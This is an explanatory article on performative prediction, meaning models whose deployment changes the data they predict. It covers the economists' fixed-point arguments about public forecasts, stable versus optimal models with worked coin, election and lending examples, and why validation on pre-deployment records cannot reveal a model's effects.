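# Performative prediction: models that change the data they predict

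## How a prediction can change its own outcome

Performative prediction is prediction in which deploying a model changes the distribution of the data that the model predicts. Some of these predictions are self-fulfilling, meaning that acting on them makes the predicted event more likely. Credit scoring is a standard example. A bank estimates that an applicant is likely to default on a loan and charges a higher interest rate to cover itself, and the higher payments make default more likely. A traffic forecast can instead be self-negating, because acting on it makes the predicted event less likely. A navigation service forecasts that a road will be clear, drivers turn onto it, and the road becomes congested.

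The subject became a branch of machine-learning theory in 2020, when the first version of its founding paper, *Performative Prediction*, appeared. In it, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) give further examples: crime forecasts direct police patrols that may deter crime, recommendations shape tastes, and stock-price predictions set off trades that move the price. In *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) trace the name to an older term from the philosophy of language, "performative utterance", which means a sentence whose speaker does something by saying it, such as "I promise".

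A self-fulfilling prediction can still be inaccurate. Suppose the bank's records put an applicant's chance of default at 20%, and the more expensive loan raises it to 26%. The bank was right to see a risk of default, but its estimate was too low. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that a model that took the interest rate into account might correct this error. A self-negating prediction is not always a failure. Some US school districts predict which students are unlikely to graduate so that staff can help them, and the districts want those predictions to turn out wrong.

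### What supervised learning assumes

Supervised learning is the usual way to build such models. The builder starts from past cases, each with features x (facts available beforehand, such as income and payment history) and an outcome y (whether the borrower defaulted). A model turns features into a prediction, and its parameters θ are the adjustable numbers that determine how. A loss function then scores each prediction against the outcome. Under squared loss, a predicted default chance of 0.2 costs 0.04 if the borrower repays and 0.64 if the borrower defaults. The model's risk, which has nothing to do with the borrower's risk of default, is its expected loss over the distribution D of cases:

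Risk(θ, D) = E[ℓ(θ; z)], where z = (x, y) is a case drawn at random from D.

The goal of training is to find the θ with the lowest risk. Nobody observes the whole distribution, so the builder has to estimate the risk from a sample. A bank with 10,000 old loans might fit the model on 8,000 and hold out the other 2,000 as a validation set. The model's average loss on those 2,000 is a fair estimate of its risk, because they come from the same distribution as the rest and weren't used in the fitting. To use that estimate as a forecast for next year's loans, the bank must also assume that those loans will come from D, whichever model it deploys.

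Performativity violates this last assumption. The 2,000 held-out borrowers paid interest rates the bank set by its old method, but next year's borrowers will pay rates that depend on the new model.

A prediction can change its own outcome only if someone acts on it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) therefore goes too far in claiming that this happens whenever a model's prediction concerns people. Economists were arguing about what follows when people act on predictions long before machine learning researchers took up the question.

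### Can a public forecast come true?

Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, wrote a book on economic forecasting during a fellowship at Harvard and published it in 1928. Harvard's forecasting service claimed to find regular patterns in the business cycle. Morgenstern thought the economy was too complex for that. He also argued that even if a forecaster's method were perfect, a widely accepted forecast "itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure" (quoted in Friedman's *Fortune Tellers*, 2014). He illustrated this with Sherlock Holmes and Professor Moriarty, each guessing what the other will do and adjusting to the guess. In a 1935 article, quoted in the University of St Andrews' short biography *Oskar Morgenstern*, he called this an "endless chain" of reactions and counter-reactions that no act of knowledge could break.

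An election puts numbers on the chain. Suppose a candidate has a 90% chance of winning if nobody publishes a forecast. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) offers a simple formula for the case in which a confident forecast makes the race closer, for instance because the favourite's supporters stay at home. With a starting chance of 90% the formula becomes

R(ŷ) = 0.9 − 1.6(ŷ − 0.5)²

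where ŷ is the published chance and R(ŷ), the response function, is the chance that results from publishing it. Publish 90%, and the true chance drops to 64%. Publish 64% instead, and supporters turn out again, so the chance is 87%. Publish 87% and it is 68%. The swings happen to shrink in this example, but every one of these forecasts is wrong, and wrong because people heard it.

Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about prices, and Herbert Simon, writing about election forecasts, replied in 1954. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished a private prediction, which changes nothing because nobody hears it, from a public one. They then asked whether some public prediction ŷ equals the outcome it causes, R(ŷ). Such a ŷ is a fixed point of R. The three economists proved that one exists if the outcome is bounded and R is continuous.

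When the forecast is a single number between 0 and 1, a simple graph is enough for the proof. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, a survey with the same main title as the founding paper, present it roughly as follows. In a square with the forecast along the bottom and the outcome up the side, the two are equal on the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. The curve showing how the outcome responds to the forecast starts on the left edge, on or above the diagonal, and ends on the right edge, on or below it. If the curve is continuous, it must touch the diagonal somewhere, and a forecast at that point comes true. This is an application of the intermediate value theorem. For several quantities at once, the same conclusion follows from a deeper result, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem.

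In the election the curve crosses the diagonal once:

| Published chance | Resulting chance |
|---|---|
| 50% | 90% |
| 70% | 84% |
| 77.7% | 77.7% |
| 90% | 64% |
| 100% | 50% |

So a forecaster who publishes 77.7% will be right. Morgenstern's chain does end, and a forecaster who knows R can find the end by solving an equation. Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that social prediction is difficult mainly for the same reasons as private prediction, and that publishing a prediction does not in itself make accuracy impossible.

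That conclusion rests on continuity. Change the example so that the favourite's supporters respond all at once. If the published chance is 70% or less they vote as usual and the candidate has a 90% chance; if it is anything above 70% many of them stay at home and the chance is 60%. Now no forecast comes true. Every figure up to 70% is too low, and every figure above it is too high. On the drawing, the pencil leaves the paper at exactly the point where it would have had to cross the diagonal. Morgenstern's own illustration has this form. Holmes must get off the train at one station or another, and if he hears which one Moriarty expects, he will pick a different one. (Simon's vote shares also move in steps, strictly speaking, because voters come in whole numbers. In a large electorate those steps are too small to matter, unless voters switch in a block.)

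The theorem also does not determine how many correct forecasts there are. In a bank run, people withdraw their money because they expect others to. If they believe a forecast that everyone will withdraw, it comes true and the bank fails, but a forecast that nobody will withdraw would also come true if they believed it, and the bank would survive.

A more practical objection is that R has to be known to the forecaster. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the forecaster must therefore know how far people will believe the forecast, because each degree of belief has its own correct forecast. In the election, if the reaction were half as strong, the correct forecast would be about 82%. A correct forecast might therefore exist without any forecaster ever finding it. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied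 a richer setting, a general model of exchange under uncertainty, and found that a statistically correct forecast may not exist even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless it draws on a very narrow class of data.

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) answers much of this objection, at least for forecasts that are allowed to be random. It proves that a forecaster who does not know how people respond can still find predictions that match outcomes on average, by publishing forecasts and observing what happens. The result holds even if a small change in the forecast causes a large jump in the response, provided that outcomes stay within fixed bounds. The error shrinks in proportion to the inverse square root of the number of observations, as in ordinary statistics.

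A forecaster can get around the jump by choosing the forecast at random. Across many elections like the one with the 70% threshold, the forecaster could publish 70% in about 35% of them and 71% in the rest. The average forecast would then be about 70.6%, and the favourite would win about 70.6% of the elections. This is a weaker kind of correctness than the kind sought in the 1954 papers, because the favourite would still win 90% of the elections with a 70% forecast. Perdomo's guarantee covers a chosen collection of checks, which would have to exclude any check that separates 70% from 71% this sharply.

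Morgenstern was mistaken to hold that publishing a forecast always makes it wrong. But a forecaster who predicts what would have happened without publication, and then publishes that prediction, should expect it to be wrong.

### Drift, Goodhart's law and the Lucas critique

Three older ideas are close enough to performativity to cause confusion.

Machine-learning practitioners have long known that data change over time, which they call concept drift or distribution shift. Drift can have any cause. A recession, for example, raises defaults whichever model the bank uses. Performativity covers only the change that depends on the model. The two kinds of change can look identical in a bank's monthly figures, and the usual response to both is to retrain on newer data. Perdomo and colleagues argue that researchers studying drift have struggled to agree on a common language and objective because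 drift includes every source of change. Their framework avoids this difficulty by assuming that the deployed model alone determines the distribution of the data, so that the same model always produces the same distribution. No real bank satisfies that assumption, but it isolates the one kind of change that the model's owner can control.

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Some cases of performative prediction fit this law. If the number of books in a household helps to predict a student's success, and a university admits students on that prediction, families can buy books to improve their children's chances of admission. But Kehrenberg and colleagues reject the idea that the field is Goodhart's law under a new name, because a prediction can change its outcome without anyone trying to manipulate it. Drivers who follow a navigation service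 onto a clear road just want to get home, and the borrower with the expensive loan would much prefer the score to be wrong.

The Lucas critique is the idea closest to performative prediction. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that relationships estimated from past data are no guide to the effects of a new policy, because people change how they make decisions when the policy changes. The textbook case is the historical link between inflation and unemployment, which economists had mistaken for a trade-off that governments could exploit. Perdomo treats the problem of performative forecasts as central to this critique, and the resemblance is clear if a deployed model is thought of as a policy. But the two differ in two ways. First, Lucas was concerned with a government that changes its policy and uses a model to work out the consequences, whereas in performative prediction deploying the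 model causes the change. Second, the critique depends on people revising their decisions in response to new incentives, whereas a borrower charged a higher interest rate can default without revising any decision, because the money runs out sooner.

### From one forecast to a predictive model

The 1954 result concerned a single published number, such as next season's price. A bank's model instead makes a separate prediction for every applicant, and each prediction affects that applicant through the rate they pay. The bank then sees the sum of many individual effects. This difference is one of three that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner identify between performative prediction and its origins in economics.

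Another difference is that the models are imperfect. Grunberg and Modigliani assumed that a correct private prediction was available and asked whether publishing it would make it wrong. In machine learning, the builder picks the best model from a limited family, such as weighted sums of a dozen features, and often no model in the family would predict perfectly even if nobody reacted. A price forecast that comes true has no error, so no other forecast can be better, but a model that always makes some errors has to be judged by comparing its loss with that of other models, each of which would have produced different data.

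Finally, the economists let only the outcome respond. In Perdomo and colleagues' framework, the features can respond too, as when loan applicants change their payment habits because they know a model will use them. A response function that maps one number to another cannot represent this, so the framework uses a distribution map, D(θ), which gives the full distribution of features and outcomes that would result from deploying each model.

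## The stable model and the best model

Given a distribution map, there are two reasonable ways to define a good model, and they usually lead to different models. A stable model would not change if it were retrained. An optimal model has the lowest loss once people have responded to it.

### Definitions

A bank doesn't usually know its distribution map. It only gets samples from D(θ), which are applicants and their repayments, for the models it has deployed. Perdomo and colleagues interpret the map causally, so D(θ) is the distribution that would result from setting the model to θ. That may differ from the data that accompanied the model in the past, for example if the bank used it during a recession.

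The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ))

The parameters appear twice because the model both makes the predictions and affects the data. Perdomo and colleagues separate these roles in the decoupled performative risk, Risk(θ, D(φ)), which is the loss of model θ on the data produced by deploying another model φ. A bank estimates this risk whenever it tests a new model on records collected under the old one.

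A model θ_PS is performatively stable if no other model has a lower loss on the data that θ_PS produces:

θ_PS minimizes Risk(θ, D(θ_PS)) over all θ

A model θ_PO is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk:

θ_PO minimizes Risk(θ, D(θ)) over all θ

The test for stability compares all candidate models on the same data, the distribution D(θ) that results from deploying the model θ being tested, while the test for optimality evaluates each candidate on the data that would result from deploying that candidate. An optimal model therefore never has a higher performative risk than a stable one. If the model does not influence the data, D(θ) is the same for every θ, and both definitions reduce to ordinary supervised learning.

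Sensitivity measures how strong the influence is. The map has sensitivity ε if, for every pair of models,

W(D(θ), D(φ)) ≤ ε‖θ − φ‖

Here ‖θ − φ‖ is the distance between the two sets of parameters, and W is the earth mover's distance between the two distributions. If each distribution is a pile of earth, W is the least work needed to turn one pile into the other, where work is the amount of earth moved times the distance it moves. Shifting a tenth of the cases by one unit takes 0.1 units of work. The value of ε therefore depends on the units of the features, and values from different problems can't be compared directly.

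### A biased coin

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a coin whose bias depends on a feature X, which is either +1 or −1, and on the model's own score:

Chance of heads = 1/2 + μX + εθX

The model predicts heads with probability 1/2 + θX. The coin's bias without the model's influence is μ, and ε is the strength of that influence and also the sensitivity of the map. Both are 0.2 in this example. In the bank's case, heads is a default and X = +1 marks applicants with a poor payment record. With a neutral score, these applicants default 70% of the time, and a higher score makes default more likely. For applicants with X = −1, each probability is one minus the first group's, so it is enough to follow the first group.

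If heads has chance p and the model predicts q, the expected squared loss is (p − q)² + p(1 − p). The first part is the model's error. The second is the coin's own uncertainty, which is greatest at p = 1/2 and which a better prediction can't remove so long as p stays the same. Now test a model θ on data that a model φ produced. Then p = 1/2 + μ + εφ and q = 1/2 + θ, and the loss simplifies to

Risk(θ, D(φ)) = 1/4 − 2θ(μ + εφ) + θ²

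The ordinary solution ignores the influence, so ε = 0. The slope in θ is then −2μ + 2θ, which is zero at θ = μ = 0.2.

To find the stable model, we hold φ fixed and minimize over θ. This gives θ = μ + εφ, the model that retraining on φ's data would return. Retraining on a stable model's own data returns the same model, so θ = μ + εθ, and θ = μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25.

To find the optimal solution, we set φ = θ before minimizing, so that the data change with the model. This gives PR(θ) = 1/4 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ², which is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.333.

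| Model | θ | Predicted chance when X = +1 | Resulting chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.2 | 70% | 74% |
| Stable | 0.25 | 75% | 75% |
| Optimal | 0.333 | 83.3% | 76.7% |

The optimal model has a slightly lower loss than the stable model, 0.183 against 0.1875, even though only the stable model is right on average. Its exaggerated score moves the probability of default further from 50%, which makes the outcome easier to predict. Near the stable point, a small exaggeration adds very little to the loss through error, because the error is squared, but it reduces the uncertainty roughly in proportion to its size. Retraining on the optimal model's data would return θ = 0.267, so the optimal model isn't stable. If scores pushed outcomes the other way, with ε = −0.2, the optimal model would understate the risk, predicting 64.3% where 67.1% default.

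"Optimal" means only that the model has the lowest loss. In the bank's case, the optimal model achieves a lower loss partly by causing more of the applicants with poor records to default.

Kabra and Patel (2024), in *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity*, show that the gap depends on this influence over uncertainty. They study a model that predicts a number under squared loss. If deployment shifts only the average of that number, and by less than the model moved, the stable and optimal models are the same. If deployment also changes the spread, by σ per unit of θ, the stable model's risk exceeds the optimal model's by a fraction σ²/(1 − m)², where m is the shift in the average per unit of θ. With σ and m both at 0.5, the stable model has twice the risk. For a coin, changing the chance of heads changes both the average and the spread.

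### When no stable model exists

In another example from Perdomo and colleagues, the model is a single number θ between 0 and 1, the loss is (y − θ)², and the outcome y is 0 if θ ≥ 1/2 and 1 otherwise. If the deployed θ is at least 1/2, every outcome is 0 and the best model for that data is θ = 0, while any smaller θ makes every outcome 1, for which the best model is θ = 1. Retraining therefore alternates between 0 and 1 forever, and no model is stable. There is still an optimal model, θ = 1/2, with a loss of 1/4, although every outcome it produces is 0.

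This is the broken curve from the election example, with a loss function added. Such a jump is plausible because decisions often follow a cut-off. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) cite public schools, such as those in Wisconsin, that give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a threshold. They also prove that a deployer who can choose at random among several models can get as close to stability as desired, whatever the distribution map.

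Without randomness, guaranteeing a stable model requires some continuity. Perdomo and colleagues prove that one exists if the sensitivity is finite, the loss is continuous and convex in the parameters (bowl-shaped, perhaps with a flat bottom), and the parameters lie in a closed and bounded range. The proof uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, a generalization of Brouwer's. An optimal model may not exist when outcomes can jump, although they write that one always does. If the cut-off in the example is moved to 0.4 and the outcome is 0 only above it, the loss falls towards 0.16 as θ comes down to 0.4, then jumps to 0.36 at 0.4. No model is optimal, because for every model above the cut-off there is a slightly better one closer to it.

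### Nash and Stackelberg equilibria

Game theory has an older version of this distinction. The deployer can be treated as one player, who chooses a model θ, and the population as the other, which chooses a distribution of data. The population's best reply to θ is D(θ). In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only their own choice. So the distribution must be D(θ), and θ must be the best model for it, which is the definition of stability. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player commits first and takes the other's reply into account. A deployer who commits first minimizes Risk(θ, D(θ)), which is the definition of optimality.

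In the coin example, a Nash player sees a coin that lands heads 75% of the time and predicts 75%. This player assumes the coin's bias is fixed, in which case a higher prediction would only add error. A Stackelberg leader knows that a higher prediction will make heads more likely, and so predicts 83.3%.

Perdomo and colleagues connect performative prediction to Stackelberg games in the case where applicants adjust their features to a bank's rule. For published forecasts, *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) proves the connection to Nash equilibria, using a second player who is rewarded for matching the true response to the forecast. *Performative Scenario Optimization* (2026) gives a similar proof for a decision-maker who must also keep the risk of a bad outcome below a limit. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) goes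 from games to performative prediction instead. It turns a two-player game into a problem of classifying people who adapt, so that a stable point of that problem gives an approximate Nash equilibrium of the original game.

But the population need not be acting strategically. *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback* (2022) supports the Stackelberg reading only if we treat D(θ) as a best response under some unspecified utility function. That assumption is natural for an applicant who pays off a credit card to improve a credit score, but it is a mathematical convenience for a borrower who defaults because the interest rate was too high.

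The deployer does not always lead, either. In *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) argue that the order of play depends on who adapts faster. If a bank refits its model every night and its applicants take years to change their habits, the bank is following the applicants. The paper also identifies standard settings in which both sides do better when the deployer follows.

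### How far apart can the two models be?

If stable and optimal models were always close, the distinction would hardly matter in practice. Perdomo and colleagues prove a bound on the distance between any stable model and any optimal one:

‖θ_PO − θ_PS‖ ≤ 2Lε/γ

L is the highest rate at which the loss can change as the data change. The constant γ is the strong convexity of the loss, which measures how sharply the loss curves upwards as the parameters move away from their best values for fixed data.

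To prove the bound, let d be the distance between the two models. On the stable model's data, the optimal model's loss is higher than the stable model's by at least γd²/2, because of the loss function's curvature. The optimal model has the lowest loss when each model is evaluated on the data it produces, so switching to its own data must lower its loss by at least γd²/2. The two models' data are at most εd apart, so the switch can lower the loss by at most Lεd. Hence γd²/2 ≤ Lεd, and dividing by γd/2 gives the bound.

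For the coin, γ = 2, and L = 2 if θ can be anything from 0 to 1. The bound is 0.4, and the true distance is 0.083.

Perdomo and colleagues concluded that where retraining converges, the resulting model approximately minimizes the performative risk. A year later two of them took much of this back. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, construct a problem in which the only stable model has the highest performative risk of all. The data always equal z = εθ, and the loss is −βθz + (γ/2)θ². On the model's own data this becomes

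PR(θ) = (γ/2 − εβ)θ²

Unless ε = γ/β, the only stable model is θ = 0. If ε > γ/(2β), the bracket is negative, so θ = 0 maximizes the performative risk.

For example, the formula can describe a shop deciding how heavily to promote a product. Let θ be the level of promotion, from 0 to 10, and let z be demand. Revenue is θz, promotion costs θ²/2, and the loss is cost minus revenue, so β = γ = 1. Suppose demand is 0.75θ. With promotion at 8, demand is 6 and the shop makes a profit of 16. If demand stayed at 6, the best level of promotion would be 6, so the manager cuts promotion to 6. Demand then falls to 4.5 and profit to 9. The manager next cuts promotion to 4.5, and profit falls to about 5. Each cut is the right decision for the demand the manager has just seen, but repeated cuts drive promotion, demand and profit toward zero, when promotion at 10 would have earned 25.

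The outcome depends on the influence ratio ρ = εβ/γ, where β, the smoothness of the loss, is how fast the loss's slope in θ can change with the data. Retraining is guaranteed to converge to the stable model if ρ is below 1. In this problem the stable model is the worst one whenever ρ is above 1/2, so retraining converges to the worst model when ρ is between 1/2 and 1.

This doesn't contradict the distance bound. In the shop, L is 10, because each unit of demand is worth 10 at full promotion. The bound is 2 × 10 × 0.75 / 1 = 15, but no level of promotion is more than 10 away from the stable one. In general, the bound for this problem is 2ρ times the largest allowed θ, so it rules nothing out once ρ reaches 1/2. "Close" has to be judged against the range of models available, and a wider range makes the possible difference in risk arbitrarily large.

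*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* has an example that is a forecast in the ordinary sense, which the shop's arguably is not. The backers of a fundraising campaign follow a published forecast very closely. If the forecast is p, up to 80%, the campaign succeeds with a chance of 0.024 + 0.97p, and above 80% the chance stays at 80%. The only stable forecast is 80%, with a squared loss of 0.16. A forecast of 0% leaves the campaign a 2.4% chance and has a loss of only 0.024. The optimal forecast is therefore 0%, as far as possible from the stable one, because publishing it makes the campaign almost certain to fail.

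Miller and colleagues prove that the performative risk is convex when the model's influence is small enough (ρ at most 1/2), given a further condition on how the distributions for different models blend. The coin, with ρ = 0.2, is in this range, and its stable model's risk is about 2% above the minimum. The claim that stable models are nearly optimal is reasonable in this range, but it does not hold in every case where retraining converges.

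### One deployer, no memory, no outside change

The analysis so far assumes that a single model determines the data, but most borrowers can apply to more than one bank. If the coin example includes a second bank with the same influence as the first, the chance of heads becomes 1/2 + μX + ε(θ₁ + θ₂)X. Neither bank then has a distribution map of its own, because its data also depend on the other bank's model. If each bank fits its model to the data it sees, both settle at θ = 0.333, instead of the 0.25 that a single bank would reach.

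*Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (2022) calls this a performatively stable equilibrium and contrasts it with a Nash equilibrium among the deployers, in which each accounts for its own effect on the data and takes the other models as given. (The players here are the banks, so "Nash" no longer corresponds to stability.) For the two banks, the Nash equilibrium is θ = 0.5, where both predict that applicants with poor records will certainly default, and 90% of them do. Deployers may also never reach an equilibrium. Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, prove that several deployers predicting the same outcome can converge if they update cautiously, and can become chaotic in the strict mathematical sense if they don't.

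The framework also assumes that a model produces the same data whatever came before it. In *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020) let the response depend on the current state of the population as well as on the model. Their setting covers groups that learn about a new rule at different speeds. A model and a distribution are then stable together if the distribution no longer changes under the model and the model is the best one for that distribution. If the population always reaches the same final distribution under a given model, D(θ) can stand for that distribution, and the original definitions then describe the long run. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that drivers may reach such a state within hours, while loan applicants may take years. If a bank replaces its model every quarter, its applicants might never reach that state.

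The assumption that nothing else changes the data is the least realistic, and also the easiest to relax. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, mix the two sources of change:

D_t(θ) = (1 − α_t)D(θ) + α_t P_t

P_t is the part of the data at time t that the model can't affect, and α_t is its share. Under suitable conditions, stable and optimal models still exist at each moment, but they change over time, so the deployer has to keep updating the model to track them. Retraining on the latest data works well if P_t changes slowly, but poorly if it changes abruptly. A large α_t does help the deployer in one way, because it reduces the model's influence on the data from ε to (1 − α_t)ε.

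A small outside change can move the stable model a long way. In *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026), an outcome has probability a + kθ when the forecast is θ, and the stable forecast is a/(1 − k). If k = 0.9 and a = 0.05, the stable forecast is 50%. If an outside event then raises a by one percentage point, the stable forecast becomes 60%.

The definitions accurately describe a model's long-run effect when other influences are steady. Where rivals, history or the economy matter as much as the model, the stable model keeps changing, if there is a single one at all.

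### What a deployer can check

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a simple test for stability, which is to deploy the model, collect data, and fit the best model to those data. If the new model doesn't beat the deployed one on those data, the deployed model is stable, up to sampling error. With 400 tosses of the coin, the estimate of θ has a standard error of about 0.02. That is small enough to easily distinguish the optimal model from a stable one, since retraining changes the optimal model's θ from 0.333 to 0.267, but a difference between 0.25 and 0.26 would be hard to detect.

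The test works only if people have already responded to the model. Suppose a bank has been giving everyone a neutral score and switches to the ordinary model, θ = 0.2. Until the new scores affect borrowers, the data still come from the old regime and the best fit to them is 0.2, so the model passes the test even though it is unstable.

No such test exists for optimality. As Kehrenberg and colleagues put it, stability is a property of a single model, whereas optimality involves all of them, each on the data it would produce. Those data don't exist for models that nobody has deployed. For example, a second coin could have μ = 0.25 and be unaffected by its score. Under the model θ = 0.25, this coin and the one above both land heads 75% of the time when X = +1 and 25% of the time when X = −1, but the model is optimal only for the second coin. The deployer could not tell which coin they have from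 a million tosses under θ = 0.25, but could from a few thousand under a different θ.

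## Why data from before deployment cannot show a model's effects

A deployer who has only ever used one model can't tell certain coins apart, however many tosses there are on record. A bank has the same difficulty when it tests a new model on old records before deploying it. The argument has three premises:

1. Validation on old records estimates Risk(θ, D(φ)), the loss of the new model θ on the data that the old model φ produced.
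2. The loss that the bank will incur after deployment is the performative risk, Risk(θ, D(θ)).
3. Two distribution maps can agree on D(φ) and differ on D(θ).

If all three are true, the old records can't determine the new model's loss, because they would look the same under either map. More records would give a more precise estimate of Risk(θ, D(φ)), but they would not show how far that risk is from Risk(θ, D(θ)).

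Premises 1 and 2 follow from the definitions, so a critic has to dispute premise 3. Someone who knows how borrowers respond to a score can rule out some of the maps, but that knowledge must come from outside the old records, for example from an experiment or a tested theory of how borrowers behave.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner express the gap as an identity:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

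Validation estimates only the first term. The bracketed term is the change in loss that results from changing the data, and it can be positive or negative. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call lowering the first term "learning" and lowering the bracketed term "steering".

### A test that ranks three models backwards

Suppose the bank in the coin example has so far given everyone a neutral score, θ = 0. It is now choosing between the ordinary model (0.2), the stable model (0.25) and the optimal model (0.333). The loss of a model θ on data from a model φ was 1/4 − 2θ(μ + εφ) + θ², with μ and ε both 0.2. Setting φ = 0 gives the loss that the bank measures in validation:

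Risk(θ, D(0)) = 1/4 − 0.4θ + θ²

Setting φ = θ gives the loss after deployment:

PR(θ) = 1/4 − 0.4θ + 0.6θ²

For the ordinary model, the first formula gives 0.25 − 0.08 + 0.04 = 0.210 and the second gives 0.25 − 0.08 + 0.024 = 0.194. The table compares all three models and adds two other coins with the same μ but a different ε.

| Model | Loss in validation | Deployed, ε = 0.2 | Deployed, ε = 0 | Deployed, ε = −0.2 |
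|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 0.2 | 0.210 | 0.194 | 0.210 | 0.226 |
| Stable, 0.25 | 0.2125 | 0.1875 | 0.2125 | 0.2375 |
| Optimal, 0.333 | 0.228 | 0.183 | 0.228 | 0.272 |

In the bank's coin example, validation ranks the models in reverse order of how well they perform once deployed. The validation loss is too high by 2εθ², so the error is largest for the model with the most exaggerated scores, which is the best model after deployment.

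Under a neutral score, all three coins land heads 70% of the time when X = +1, so the bank's records are the same whichever coin it has. Validation is exactly right if ε is 0. If ε is −0.2, validation ranks these models correctly but understates the loss of each one.

A larger sample can make the wrong choice more likely. With 10,000 old tosses, the ordinary model would beat the stable model in validation by about five standard errors, so a bank with the first coin would almost certainly choose the wrong model.

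### How wrong a model can become

Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, calculated what happens to a model's loss when it is trained on data from one deployment and used during another. They study outcome performativity, in which predictions change outcomes but leave people's features as they were. In the simplest case,

y = g(x) + αŷ

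where g(x) is the direct contribution of the features, ŷ is the prediction the person received, and α is the strength of the prediction's influence.

Suppose an analyst ignores the lender's predictions and models y from x alone, and the model fits the old data perfectly. The lender then replaces its scoring model, so people receive different predictions. The extrapolation loss is the resulting increase in the analyst's loss. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that it is at least α²d² times half the smallest curvature of the loss function, and at most α²d² times half the largest, where d² is the average squared difference between the old and new predictions for the same people. Squared loss has a curvature of 2 everywhere, so its extrapolation loss is exactly α²d².

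For example, if α is 0.5 and every prediction changes by 0.1, every outcome changes by 0.05 and the extrapolation loss is 0.0025. Doubling either α or the change in predictions would quadruple the loss. The loss is zero only if predictions have no influence or if the old and new models make the same predictions, as when a bank retrains a stable model.

This result does not apply to the coin, where the ordinary model's loss fell from 0.210 to 0.194 after deployment. The formula correctly gives the part of the loss that comes from error, which is 0.2² × 0.2² = 0.0016 because the model predicts 70% where 74% default. But the coin's own uncertainty, p(1 − p), falls by more than this, from 0.21 to 0.1924. The proof excludes such cases by assuming a perfect fit to the old data, which leaves no uncertainty to reduce. No model predicts defaults or dropouts perfectly, so in practice a model's loss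 can rise or fall after deployment.

### Why a record of the predictions is not enough

An obvious remedy is to record the predictions that people received and use them as an extra feature. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues call this "predicting from predictions". It aims to learn a function M(x, ŷ), the average outcome for people with features x if they received the prediction ŷ. An analyst who knew M could evaluate any new model before deployment by substituting its predictions for ŷ.

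The difficulty is that most models are deterministic, meaning that they always give the same prediction to people with the same features. Suppose a lender's score is ŷ = 0.5x, where x measures a borrower's debt, and the true outcome is y = 0.2x + 0.4ŷ. In the lender's records, y always equals 0.4x. Three formulas fit those records perfectly, and they disagree about a new model that would set ŷ = x:

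| Formula for y | Under the old score, ŷ = 0.5x | Under the new score, ŷ = x |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4x | 0.4x | 0.4x |
| 0.2x + 0.4ŷ (true) | 0.4x | 0.6x |
| 0.8ŷ | 0.4x | 0.8x |

In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of the kind available would determine it. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that the effect of a deterministic model's predictions is not identifiable without further assumptions. Their proof starts with the true function M(x, ŷ), which relates outcomes to a person's features x and the prediction ŷ they received. It then constructs a second function, M(x, f(x)), which always uses the prediction of the old model f, whatever prediction the person received. Both functions fit the old data equally well, because everyone in that data received the prediction f(x). But if outcomes depend on predictions at all, the second function will be wrong about the outcomes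 under some new model.

### Three ways to identify the effect

The simplest solution is to randomize. If the lender adds some noise to its scores, borrowers with the same features receive different scores, and the analyst can compare their outcomes to measure the scores' effect. The analyst can then evaluate a new model if the old one could have given each person the new one's prediction. Noise with no upper limit, such as the noise some organisations add to protect privacy, makes this possible for every new model, while noise within a narrow range covers only models similar to the old one. Random scores would mean random interest rates, though, and Mendler-Dünner and colleagues point out that regulation prevents lenders from setting rates this way.

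The effect is also identifiable if the deployed model is more complex than the direct relation between features and outcomes. Suppose the lender's score is ŷ = 0.5x + 0.1x², and the analyst knows that debt's direct effect on the outcome is linear. With the same true formula as before, the records show y = 0.4x + 0.04x². The squared term can come only from the score, so the score's coefficient must be 0.04/0.1 = 0.4. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues expect this condition to be common, because modern models often have far more parameters than they need. But the analyst has to know how simple the direct relation is, and the records don't show that. If debt's direct effect were also curved, the analyst would wrongly attribute that curve to the score.

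Cut-offs provide a third way. When a lender sorts applicants into "high risk" and "low risk", applicants just above and just below the line are almost identical but receive different labels. If the features affect outcomes smoothly, any jump in outcomes at the line must come from the label. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. The jump shows the label's effect only on applicants close to the line. To predict its effect on applicants far from the line, the analyst must also assume that a label affects everyone equally.

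All three methods work only if an old model gave different people different predictions and people acted on those predictions. The methods would therefore not help the bank that gave every applicant a neutral score.

### A test on census records

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested whether standard learning methods can find the effect of predictions on outcomes when it is identifiable. They used 195,665 records of Californians from a 2018 census dataset, with features such as age, occupation and education, and income as the outcome. The features were real, but the researchers simulated the influence of predictions by generating each new outcome as a function of the features, plus α times a prediction, plus noise.

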